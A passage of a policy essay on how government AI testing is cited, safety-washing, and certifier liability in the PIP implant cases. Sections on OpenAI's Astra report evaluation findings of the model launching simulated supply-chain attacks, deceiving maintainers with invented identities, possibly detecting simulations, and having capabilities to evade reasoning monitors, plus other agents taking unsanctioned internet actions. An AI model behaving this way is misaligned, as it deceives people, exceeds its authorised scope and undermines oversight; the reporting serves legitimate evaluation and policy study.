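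*Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) gives the most negative assessment. It reviewed 18 experiments and concluded that government-mandated messages increased confusion in all of them, and were useless or harmful in the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions. In Green and Armstrong's own experiment, 317 people compared advertisements for two dentists who offered implants, only one of whom had credentials in the field. Those who saw Florida's mandatory disclaimer recommended the dentist without credentials more often. These findings should be read with some caution, because Green and Armstrong ran the experiment for a court case about the disclaimer and oppose such mandates on principle. They also argue, without testing it directly, that an official message makes people think an authority has carefully reviewed the product.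 If so, a disclaimer could itself create implied endorsement.

Their pessimism is hard to reconcile with Schwartz and Woloshin's results, or with a meta-analysis they cite, in which product warnings raised compliance by an average of 15.7%. One possible reason is that Schwartz and Woloshin told people something they could use (new drugs have a short safety record) and then offered them an older drug. The supplement notice says that no evaluation took place, but shoppers have to work out why that matters and what to do about it. This is only a guess, since it compares different products and studies. If it is right, "do not take this as an indication that the model is safe" will help readers less than a sentence about what the testers did not check.

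### Labels and information about AI

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about labels that certify AI systems as trustworthy. The labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, whether the stakes were low or high.

Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, showed people smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products had a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness from low to high, and others had no label. Better ratings increased trust, acceptance, intention to use the product and the price people put on it. In another experiment, reported in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, trust rose and anxiety fell as a product's rating for data security and privacy improved.

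These experiments show that people believe labels, but not that they mistake a limited test for a rating or certification, because the labels explicitly rated or certified the product. Someone who trusted a fridge with a green light had understood the label correctly. Pfeuffer's labels could also give a bad rating, whereas "the government tested this model" has no negative version. Household appliances are also a poor comparison for an AI model whose worst risks, such as help with a cyberattack, fall mainly on people who never chose to use it.

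*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an online experiment in Belgium in 2023. Kleizen and colleagues found that general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust or on their support for government AI projects. Privacy concerns and existing trust in government or in AI were better predictors. The review also cites a study in Thailand in which trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government itself. If the same is true of testing, an announcement that a model went through a federal review may reassure people who already trust the administration and leave the rest unmoved, or even suspicious.

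In another study in the review, on automated decisions, more detailed explanations led people to consider the system fairer but did not make them more willing to use it again. This is the reverse of Cherla's pattern. A study that measures only belief or only willingness is therefore weak evidence about the other. Polls have a similar limit, since a respondent can say that governments should test AI without thinking that a tested model is safe.

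### Firms and governments as buyers

Nearly all the participants in these studies were members of the public answering for themselves, but many buyers of frontier models are firms and government agencies. These buyers should be harder to mislead because they have lawyers and security staff, can ask the developer for documents, and may test the model on their own systems.

Doctors are perhaps the nearest equivalent in medicine, and they also make mistakes of this kind. Drug companies write drug labels and the FDA reviews them, but Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) write in *The Drug Facts Box* that many doctors, like many patients, assume the FDA writes them. The FDA approved a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept against the advice of its own medical and statistical reviewers, and the label did not mention their objections. FDA reviews are public but typically run to hundreds of pages. A company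 that relies on a developer's system card is in a similar position to these doctors, except that neither AI institute has to approve the card.

As a remedy, Schwartz and Woloshin propose a one-page table of how often each benefit and side effect occurs with and without the drug. They report that most consumers in their studies, which included national randomised trials, understood the table and made better decisions with it. They disclose that they co-founded and own shares in a company, Informulary. An AI institute could fill in part of such a table because it already measures, for example, how often a model completes a simulated attack.

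Professional buyers may also value a government test as protection against blame. A manager who doubts that the test proves much may still want it on file so that she can defend her decision if something goes wrong. The test then makes her more willing to buy without making her more confident in the model.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment in which people read an AI institute's disclaimer and then judged the model. The results above also do not show whom people would blame if a tested product failed. One experiment could address both questions.

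Participants would be split into five groups, and each would read a short news story about an invented model. The first group's story would not mention testing. The second group's story would say that a government institute had tested the model before release. The third group would read the same story with the institute's real disclaimer added. The fourth group's story would replace the disclaimer with a statement that the testers had spent three weeks on the model's hacking skills, had checked nothing else and could not have stopped the release. The fifth group's story would say that the government had certified the model as safe.

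Everyone would then estimate the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and say whether they would use it or buy it for their employer. Next they would learn that a criminal had used the model to attack a hospital, and divide 100 points of responsibility among the criminal, the developer, the institute and the hospital. If the second group was more confident in the model than the first, mentioning a test would have been enough to imply endorsement. If the second group was as confident as the fifth, people would be treating a test as a certificate. By the FDA's standard, the disclaimer would work if the third group was less confident than the second.

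A disclaimer can also lead people to give a test too little weight. Suppose that all participants get the figures from the earlier invented example, in which a clean result lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 7.8%. A participant who still puts the chance at 10% has ignored the test, which is the opposite error to overrating it by answering 1%.

The experiment would have to be large. Assadourian and colleagues planned for at least 388 people per group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. Five groups of that size come to 1,940 people. But if the mention of a test raised confidence by ten points and the disclaimer cancelled half of that, the experiment would have to detect a difference of five points. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, to about 1,550 per group or 7,800 in all. Online panels can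 supply that many members of the public, but people who buy AI systems for companies or ministries would be much harder to find in those numbers. A study of professional buyers would therefore have to use fewer groups or settle for detecting only large effects.

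## How developers and officials cite government tests, and the charge of safety-washing

Few customers will read a testing institute's own report. They are more likely to hear about a government test from a developer's launch material, an official's interview or a lawyer's briefing, and the developer, official or lawyer decides how much to pass on. A developer may only name the tester. It may also state what the test covered, report what the tester found (including bad results), or offer the test as a reason for releasing the model. The last of these comes closest to claiming official approval, but only naming the tester can mislead just as badly, because readers have to guess what the test covered and what the tester found.

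### How OpenAI cites its testers

In 2025 OpenAI answered a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. When asked about outside testing of its model o3, OpenAI began by saying "We've worked with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes", and it also named three private evaluators. Later in the answer, it said the American institute had received early access for "evaluations of the models' cyber and biological capabilities". The British institute had also tested for chemical risks and the ability to act autonomously, and had tested an early version of the safeguards. Readers could infer that neither government had checked o3's medical advice, but they couldn't tell whether either had found anything wrong.

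OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some bad findings. Astra is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for hacking ability, one level above "High" in its own risk policy. UK AISI gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In some runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked open-source software projects. It wrote malicious code as a contribution to a project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. This is a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. No real project was at risk, because other language models simulated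 all the tools.

A second set of UK AISI tests concerned monitoring. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. UK AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when neither wrote out its reasoning. Astra also obeyed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that Astra "has capabilities that could enable it to evade monitoring". OpenAI also included the institute's caveats that it had little time, did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and made no claim about how well people could monitor it overall. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted.

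OpenAI did not cite any of this as a reason for release. It wrote that its own alignment evaluations, which compare Astra with Sol, "make us confident in still deploying this model". It also wrote that an internal report on safeguards had informed the leadership's decision. UK AISI's findings on supply-chain attacks are in the card's chapter on alignment, so a hasty reader might mistake them for some of OpenAI's own evaluations.

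In the 2025 survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers "add an additional layer of validation for key risks", the closest it came to citing a government test as grounds for confidence. "Validation" suggests that the tester confirmed what the company already believed, whereas UK AISI has called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight", and an overseer may find that something is wrong. OpenAI's phrase doesn't amount to a claim of approval, and the company used it in answer to a questionnaire rather than in an advertisement. But the answer describes the tests favourably without giving their results.

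### The short version of the Astra card

On the day of the launch OpenAI also published a much shorter account, *Safety overview* (2026), which probably has more readers than the card. The overview names neither UK AISI nor CAISI. It refers to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its refusals) but does not identify the external testers. The card describes tests by the nonprofit SecureBio and four private organisations.

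The overview includes some bad news, such as that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to, but it leaves out the simulated attacks on open-source projects. Instead, OpenAI says Astra is "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope" than Sol.

The company has evidence for that from one of its own tests, which used very hard hacking tasks with tempting targets planted outside them. Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, because the two tests put the models in different situations, and a model could learn to leave one kind of target alone but still attack another. It is unclear whether OpenAI had AISI's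 comparison when it wrote the overview, but it did have the figure of 60 in 499. It printed that figure in the card without one for any earlier model, so readers of the card could not tell whether Astra had got better or worse.

On 9 September OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its limits, adding that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. The opening summary now mentions the limits of the alignment tests, but the matching paragraph in the overview does not.

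In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket likewise accepted that Astra had behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but not that the model would reliably stay within its scope everywhere. Socket considered UK AISI's evaluation especially relevant to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software. Most of them will have had no say in whether anybody uses Astra, and they are unlikely to look for its system card.

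### Who decides what the public reads

A developer can usually choose which outside findings to include. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". It shows testers its summaries before release and sometimes prints agreed excerpts, but it has "the final say for what content goes in System Cards". Testers may publish freely about the released model if they retest it independently. Pre-release results fall under a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's consent.

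Those were OpenAI's general terms for outside testers in 2025, and its agreements with governments may differ. UK AISI published its post on Astra 25 days after the launch, but the timing doesn't show whether it was free to publish or had to get permission first. This affects how strongly the bad findings in the Astra card suggest candour, because OpenAI had less to gain by leaving them out if UK AISI could publish them anyway.

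One company's documents cannot show how its competitors cite government tests, but the same survey shows that in 2025 companies differed in whether they used independent testers and named them. Elon Musk's company xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing of its model for dangerous capabilities before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it had commissioned such testing but preferred not to name the testers. An unnamed tester adds little to a company's prestige, but nobody can check the claim that testing took place.

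By May 2026 xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had agreements with CAISI. UK AISI has also announced collaborations with the last two, titled "Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind" and "Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety". An agreement to test is weaker evidence than a test, since the tester may not yet have examined anything. With these announcements, the government itself adds to the impression of endorsement. A drug regulator would be unlikely to announce that it was deepening its partnership with a company whose drug it was about to examine. UK AISI has good reason to write this way, because it depends on the companies' goodwill for access, but a company can link to the announcement whatever the results of later tests.

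### An FDA for AI

A White House official made the clearest claim that government testing would prove a model safe. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a possible executive order on new AI models. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that he said models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

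Besides describing a plan, Hassett spoke about work already under way on Anthropic's Mythos. In Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026), he says that the government and companies were making sure that Mythos had been "tested left and right to make sure that it doesn't cause any harm" to American businesses or the government. No test can show that a model won't cause any harm, for the reasons given earlier. The United States also had few government testers. The same report cites an estimate by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, that CAISI had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024.

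Hassett's comparison with drugs also carried people's beliefs about the FDA over to AI models. A quarter of the adults in Schwartz and Woloshin's survey thought that approved drugs have no serious side effects, and someone who believes this would expect a tested model to be very safe after hearing the comparison.

Government policy soon moved away from his description. Tech Policy Press reported that the draft order was voluntary for developers, and argued that the FDA analogy collapsed when President Trump cancelled the signing an hour beforehand because the order might slow innovation. He signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks later (Associated Press, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The White House adviser David Sacks then denied that the new order would create an "FDA for AI", pointing out that it forbids a new licensing regime, according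 to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) from NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site.

Sacks was reassuring people who feared that the government would delay new models. His correction was about the government's powers, so someone who had concluded from Hassett's remarks that testing proves a model safe could hear Sacks and still believe it.

News reports can create a similar impression by mentioning testing and approval together. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* covered CAISI's new agreements with developers and also reported that the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models. Both statements were accurate, but a hurried reader might conclude that the agreements were the pre-clearance.

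### Advisers and buyers

Professional advisers sometimes describe the tests in stronger terms than the testers do. The law firm Pinsent Masons published an article, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, about two models that had misbehaved during one of UK AISI's tests. Its photo caption said that the institute tests frontier models "to make sure they are safe to be put into public use". AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role more modestly, as evaluating what models can do and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". The caption is weak evidence because somebody may have written it quickly, but it did appear on the website of a firm that companies pay for careful wording.

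Purchasing rules could have a larger effect, since a ministry or bank that required a government test would turn it into a qualification. A limited search found no tender or procurement rule that does this for UK AISI or CAISI. If one appears, its wording will matter. If a form asked only whether a government body had tested the model, with "yes" and "no" as the options, the supplier of a product based on Astra could truthfully tick "yes", and the buyer would not learn about the 60 runs.

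### What critics mean by safety-washing

Safety-washing is the use of safety activity to make a product or company look safer than the evidence shows. The term follows "greenwashing", for exaggerated environmental claims. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu gave a closely related warning that a badly designed audit, or one without clear standards, can falsely assure people that a company follows laws and norms, and so hide the problems it should have exposed. They therefore wanted anyone who relies on an audit to know who conducted it, what they examined, why, and by which standards.

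By those criteria, OpenAI's account of the UK AISI tests is better than a bare mention but still incomplete. The card identifies the tester, describes the exercises and gives figures. It contains no standard for judging them, because nobody has settled how many unsanctioned attacks in 499 simulated runs would be too many. OpenAI could therefore report 60 and release the model without exceeding any agreed limit.

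In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to public services such as hospitals and universities. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's internal controls and records instead of its actual work, and that they largely produce comfort. He also discussed how the public has long expected financial auditors to catch fraud, while the profession has tended to say that this is not its main job. AI testers face much the same mismatch when they write that their evaluations are not findings of safety.

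Power's account of auditing fits the tests themselves less well. UK AISI staff put Astra in a difficult situation and watched it deceive simulated developers, rather than inspecting OpenAI's paperwork and concluding that its procedures were in order. If there is a ritual, it comes later, when a buyer records that a test took place and nobody in the buyer's office reads the result.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has criticised UK AISI more directly. Its main objections are that AISI relies on companies for access, that it cannot stop a release, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about the products people build with it. The first two objections bear most on safety-washing, because a company that can decline a test and ignore its findings may still take part to gain some credit for cooperating.

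That shows an incentive, but not that a company has acted on it. To prove the charge, a critic would have to show that the company's use of a test gives people a stronger impression of safety than the findings justify. Nobody seems to have run the experiment described earlier, so there is no evidence about impressions, but the texts allow a partial judgement. The charge is weak against the Astra system card, where OpenAI prints some of the most damaging results about its own product. It is stronger against the overview, where the company made a favourable claim about staying within scope and left out a government finding on that subject. The charge is stronger there because of this omission, not because of any use of the government's name.

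### A different, technical meaning

AI researchers also use "safety-washing" in a narrower sense, which comes from *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024) by Richard Ren and colleagues. Ren and colleagues asked whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflect safer models or simply more capable ones. For many models, they used principal component analysis to combine correlated scores on general capability benchmarks into a single capability score. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

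If the correlation is near 1, a company can raise its "safety" score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for several popular safety benchmarks. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general progress in capability as progress in safety. This can happen without any audit or government involvement, and even without an intention to mislead, if researchers believe their benchmark measures safety.

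Government hacking tests mostly avoid this problem because the testers treat capability as the danger, so a high score is a warning. But people outside the testing institute can take the same score as praise. UK AISI reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch, an outlet that covers digital policy, headlined its summary *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which a company shopping for a capable model could read as a recommendation.

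Government tests can also count against a weaker model. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. A customer might hold that against Kimi K3, although being worse at hacking makes a model less dangerous in that respect. The institutes disclaimed any endorsement in their report on o1, but a ranking can influence buyers even if they have read the disclaimer.

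### Faults that testers found

Defenders of government testing can reply that it improves the models, whatever companies say about it afterwards. The clearest American example is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. In 2025 CAISI found security weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed them. The fixes made the agent safer for people who used it after that, including those who had never heard of CAISI.

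This is a good answer to anyone who calls the tests pointless, but it does not settle the complaint about safety-washing, because publicity about a useful test can still be misleading. Similarly, a mechanic may repair a car's brakes, and the dealer may then tell customers that an expert has checked the whole car.

It is also hard to know what a repaired fault implies about the faults that remain. One rough method, borrowed from wildlife surveys, compares what two independent teams find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's own staff find 12 faults in a model and a government institute finds 10. If *m* of the faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

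*N* = (12 × 10) / *m*.

If both teams found 6 of the same faults, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. If they found only 2 of the same faults, the estimate rises to 60. Together they have found 20, so about 40 remain. The institute found 10 faults in both cases and could issue the same press release. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, which is false for AI models, and hard-to-find faults usually make the estimate too low. But it shows why "the government found ten faults and we fixed them" could describe a model nearly free of known kinds of fault or one full of them.

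The public record of repairs probably also makes testing look better than it is. When a tester finds a fault and the developer quickly fixes it, both have a reason to publicize it, since the tester looks useful and the developer looks responsible. They have less reason to publicize a fault that the developer cannot fix or has decided not to fix, because it makes neither look good.

UK AISI has nevertheless published several of these less comfortable results. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, it gave AI agents live internet access, switched off some safety filters, and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Pinsent Masons, the agents had acted against real people and organisations, although the institute knew of no resulting harm. OpenAI relayed the findings about its own model, attributing two unsanctioned actions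 to Sol. It added that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the open internet, which UK AISI also considers a possible contributing cause. The report embarrassed both the institute and two companies on whose cooperation it depends, so an institute that existed to lend those companies respectability would have had good reason not to publish it.

Astra is a harder case for both sides. UK AISI found the behaviour, OpenAI printed the finding at launch, and the institute later published its own account. Alongside the finding, OpenAI describes no change to the model in response. Elsewhere, its card describes a new system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation if it detects a serious problem, though harmful actions may happen before it steps in. UK AISI was also still investigating to what extent Astra attacked because it had recognised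 the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of danger. OpenAI may therefore have released a model with a serious fault that a government had pointed out, or one that attacked because it recognised the exercise. Customers who heard only that UK AISI had tested Astra would not know that this was unresolved.

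## The certifier's liability: TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Since 2013, French and German courts have been deciding whether TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group, must compensate people harmed by silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV was PIP's notified body, a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess whether products or manufacturers meet EU rules. Its role went well beyond that of UK AISI and CAISI, because it issued certificates that PIP legally needed to sell its implants in the EU. If courts excused even TÜV, people harmed by a tested AI model would have little hope of a claim against the tester.

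### What TÜV checked and what PIP hid

Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, a manufacturer declared that its own product met the rules and then put the CE mark on it. For implants like PIP's, the manufacturer first had to hire a notified body to examine its quality system. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the implants' design, which it certified in March 2004.

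The design file named a medical silicone gel sold under the brand Nusil. French criminal investigators established that PIP had been filling implants with a different gel since October 2002. This was industrial silicone not approved for use in the human body, and it cost about one-seventh as much as the medical gel, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and before each one PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid the evidence of the industrial one.

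TÜV inspected PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2006, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the first of two rulings on TÜV by Germany's highest civil court. In that period it did not regularly look at PIP's business records and had no implants tested. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin counted 13 visits up to January 2010 and reported that TÜV never found a breach of the rules.

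The French medical safety agency discovered the fraud when it inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. PIP was in liquidation two weeks later. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, the French health ministry and several foreign authorities recommended that women have them removed as a precaution. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence, which an appeal court upheld in 2016.

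Estimates of how many women had PIP implants vary. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported 30,000 in France and 300,000 worldwide, while the reinsurance company Gen Re put the number of potential claimants above 400,000. The newspaper also reported that the French agency had recorded more than 7,500 ruptures. More than 18,000 women in France had their implants removed.

### Why patients sued the certifier

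PIP, which had deceived the women, had no money left, and its liability insurance with Allianz covered only harm that occurred in France and its overseas territories. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected the argument that this limit discriminated by nationality (Neumann, *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*). In one French case, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, an appeal court held Allianz liable in principle to 29 patients but rejected the claims of two women who had their operations in Italy and Canada. PIP had exported 84% of its production (W Radio, *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*, 2026), so the policy probably didn't cover most of the women. Some women brought claims against the French state, but TÜV was the obvious private company with the means to pay.

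TÜV's ability to pay compensation did not make it legally liable. The Bundesgerichtshof later held that a manufacturer's insolvency does not by itself justify claims against others involved. The women therefore had to show that TÜV owed them a duty, that it had breached that duty, and that the breach had contributed to their injuries.

### The EU ruling in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012 on medical advice. She sued TÜV for at least €40,000 for pain and suffering, and asked the court to declare it liable for any future losses. She argued that TÜV would have noticed the wrong silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the Bundesgerichtshof then asked the EU court what the directive required of a notified body.

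The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The French courts later took this to mean testing devices, checking purchases of raw materials or making unannounced inspections.

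The judges also held that a notified body acts to protect the people who receive the device. This did not give Schmitt a right to damages, because the directive creates no such liability. When a negligent notified body must pay patients depends on national law, which must not treat these claims worse than comparable domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

### Germany: no breach, then a possible claim

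Schmitt lost in June 2017. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had seen no warning signs before her operation. She had pointed to a warning from the American regulator, but it concerned saline implants, and TÜV had learned of it only in 2011. A British report from 2000 concerned soya oil fillings and did not question PIP's reliability. She also argued that the danger of the product was itself a warning, since anyone could easily swap the silicone unnoticed. The court replied that an abstract danger isn't evidence against a particular manufacturer.

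Schmitt's lawyers also relied on a French official report suggesting that PIP had needed special supervision from 2002. They had filed the report in the lower court without explaining its contents, so the Bundesgerichtshof could not consider the argument when they raised it there. The judges found that TÜV had breached no duty on the facts before them, so they did not decide whether it could ever be liable to a patient.

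In February 2020, the Bundesgerichtshof ruled on a health insurer's claim against TÜV for €50,287.15, the cost of further operations on 26 women (*Urteil VII ZR 151/18*, 2020). The court first considered TÜV's contract with PIP. German law sometimes lets a third party claim under other people's contract, for example when a buyer relies on an expert valuation that the seller commissioned. The court found nothing similar here. PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market, and nobody had shown that the women had chosen their implants because of TÜV's work, which was invisible to them. Every device of this class needed a CE mark, so the mark was not a special seal of quality that could justify extra trust.

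Gen Re wrote that the CE mark suggests a product has been thoroughly tested, although many products that carry it have never been tested individually. If so, some patients may have trusted the mark more than the law entitled them to.

The insurer did better under tort law, which covers harm outside any contract. German law allows damages when someone breaches a rule intended to protect others, and the Bundesgerichtshof held that the rules on notified bodies are of this kind. It held this partly because these bodies must act independently of the manufacturers that hire them and can suspend or withdraw a certificate. The court also reasoned that certification takes the place of official approval for medical devices in Europe, so exempting certifiers like TÜV would leave them better off than a public authority, which would face at least some liability for its mistakes.

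Finally, the court reasoned that a certifier liable only to its client would have reason to fear being too strict but little reason to fear being too lax, and that claims by patients correct this imbalance. The court did not find that TÜV had been negligent, and sent the case back to Nuremberg for a decision on the facts. A limited search found no report of the outcome.

### France: the missing gel purchases

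The women won the first French ruling in November 2013, when the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. According to a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in October 2018. It faulted the appeal judges for not asking whether PIP's accounts would have shown TÜV that purchases of Nusil gel bore no relation to the number of implants sold.

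PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but had not falsified the entries for Nusil. Its recorded purchases of Nusil fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 implants of the type that was supposed to contain it.

In a separate group of cases, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It decided that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the other gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking the supplier about quantities would also have exposed it. Three months later the Paris appeal court, which was rehearing the original case, also held TÜV liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. TÜV's lawyer pointed to a contrary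 ruling from Versailles that January.

TÜV had a serious argument against the Aix court's reasoning. The EU court had said that a notified body need not examine business records without a warning sign, but the French judges had found the warning sign in those records. TÜV added that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because an auditor would have had to pick out the Nusil orders from many other materials, work out how much gel each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders.

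The Cour de cassation rejected the argument in May 2023. The auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department, and some had told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in this kind of audit. The question was therefore what they should have noticed in records they had already opened. The court's answer seems fair, because although existing stocks might explain low purchases, an auditor who finds no purchases of the main ingredient in a whole year of production should at least ask why.

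The court also upheld the liability of TÜV's French sister company, which had carried out checks as a subcontractor, but it overturned the Aix appeal court's ruling on the period of TÜV's liability. The appeal judges had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although by their own findings the fraud began later and the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to Lyon, and a limited search found no Lyon ruling.

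The main sums came in stages. The first three awards in the table were advances, which the courts ordered before medical experts had assessed each woman's injuries.

| Court and date | Women | Award to each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulon, November 2013 | 1,700 | €3,000 advance | Le Quotidien du Médecin |
| Toulon, January 2017 | 20,000 | €3,000 advance | Le Quotidien du Médecin |
| Aix-en-Provence, February 2021 | over 13,000 | €3,000 advance | DW |
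| Toulon, January 2026 | 371 | €6,000 to €47,000, final | Swissinfo |

These sums cannot be added together, because the 2021 ruling revised the 2017 one. DW's *PIP breast implants* reported that the judges in Aix rejected just over 6,200 of the claims for lack of evidence.

The Cour de cassation confirmed in two further rulings in 2024 that a certifier can be liable for inspections it should have made, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. The dispute is now about the amount of compensation. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports a French court's compensation decision for 371 women, with 2026 figures from their lawyer, Olivier Aumaître, who expected a series of similar decisions over the next two years. Of the women, 341 were British, 17 Bulgarian, 12 Irish and one Colombian.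 They were waiting for final compensation nearly sixteen years after the fraud came to light.

### One rule, two outcomes

French and German courts applied the same EU rule, and since 2020 German law has also allowed patients to sue a notified body. The main difference between the cases was the evidence. The German list of inspections includes one in November 2004, apparently the visit when, according to the French courts, the auditors should have noticed the missing gel. Schmitt had argued that invoices would have exposed PIP, but the German judges had no finding that TÜV's auditors had already checked the purchasing records and overlooked a year without purchases. The French judges learned this from the criminal investigation.

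Schmitt had her operation in December 2008, after the audit that the judges in Aix considered decisive and within the period that the Paris court set, so she might well have won on the French evidence.

The two countries' highest courts disagreed less about outside warnings than the results suggest. In France, the women also relied on earlier suspensions of silicone implants, an American refusal to approve PIP's product, and reports of ruptures. TÜV answered that PIP's recorded rupture rate was normal until late 2009. The Cour de cassation did not need to settle this dispute, because the purchasing records were enough.

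### A magazine, a ship and an aircraft

Three older cases from California and England help separate reliance from physical harm. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation* (1969), a woman said she had bought a pair of shoes because they carried the seal of the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, and had then slipped in them and been hurt. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. The publisher had not made or sold the shoes, but it had put its name to them to encourage people to buy them. The court did not make the publisher liable for every defect regardless of fault.

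In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor for a classification society, a private body that sets and checks standards for ships, let a ship with a cracked hull sail after temporary repairs. It sank with its cargo. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. The owners had not relied on the survey, they had a contractual claim against the shipowner, and insurance and shipping rules already divided the risk. The judges also worried that allowing such claims would make classification societies more defensive in work that served everyone's safety.

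In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed and injured a passenger. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. It distinguished the ship case mainly because the passenger had been physically injured. He did not have to prove that he knew about the certificate or relied on it.

If the women with PIP implants had needed to show that they relied on TÜV's work, as the buyer of the shoes had relied on the seal, most of their claims would have failed. Like the passenger, they risked physical harm whether or not they had heard of the certifier.

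### An AI institute in the certifier's place

If a patient died because a criminal attacked the hypothetical hospital with a government-tested model, further rules about the state would determine whether anyone could sue a government body at all. But the implant cases and the three older ones also show what a claimant would have to establish against a tester.

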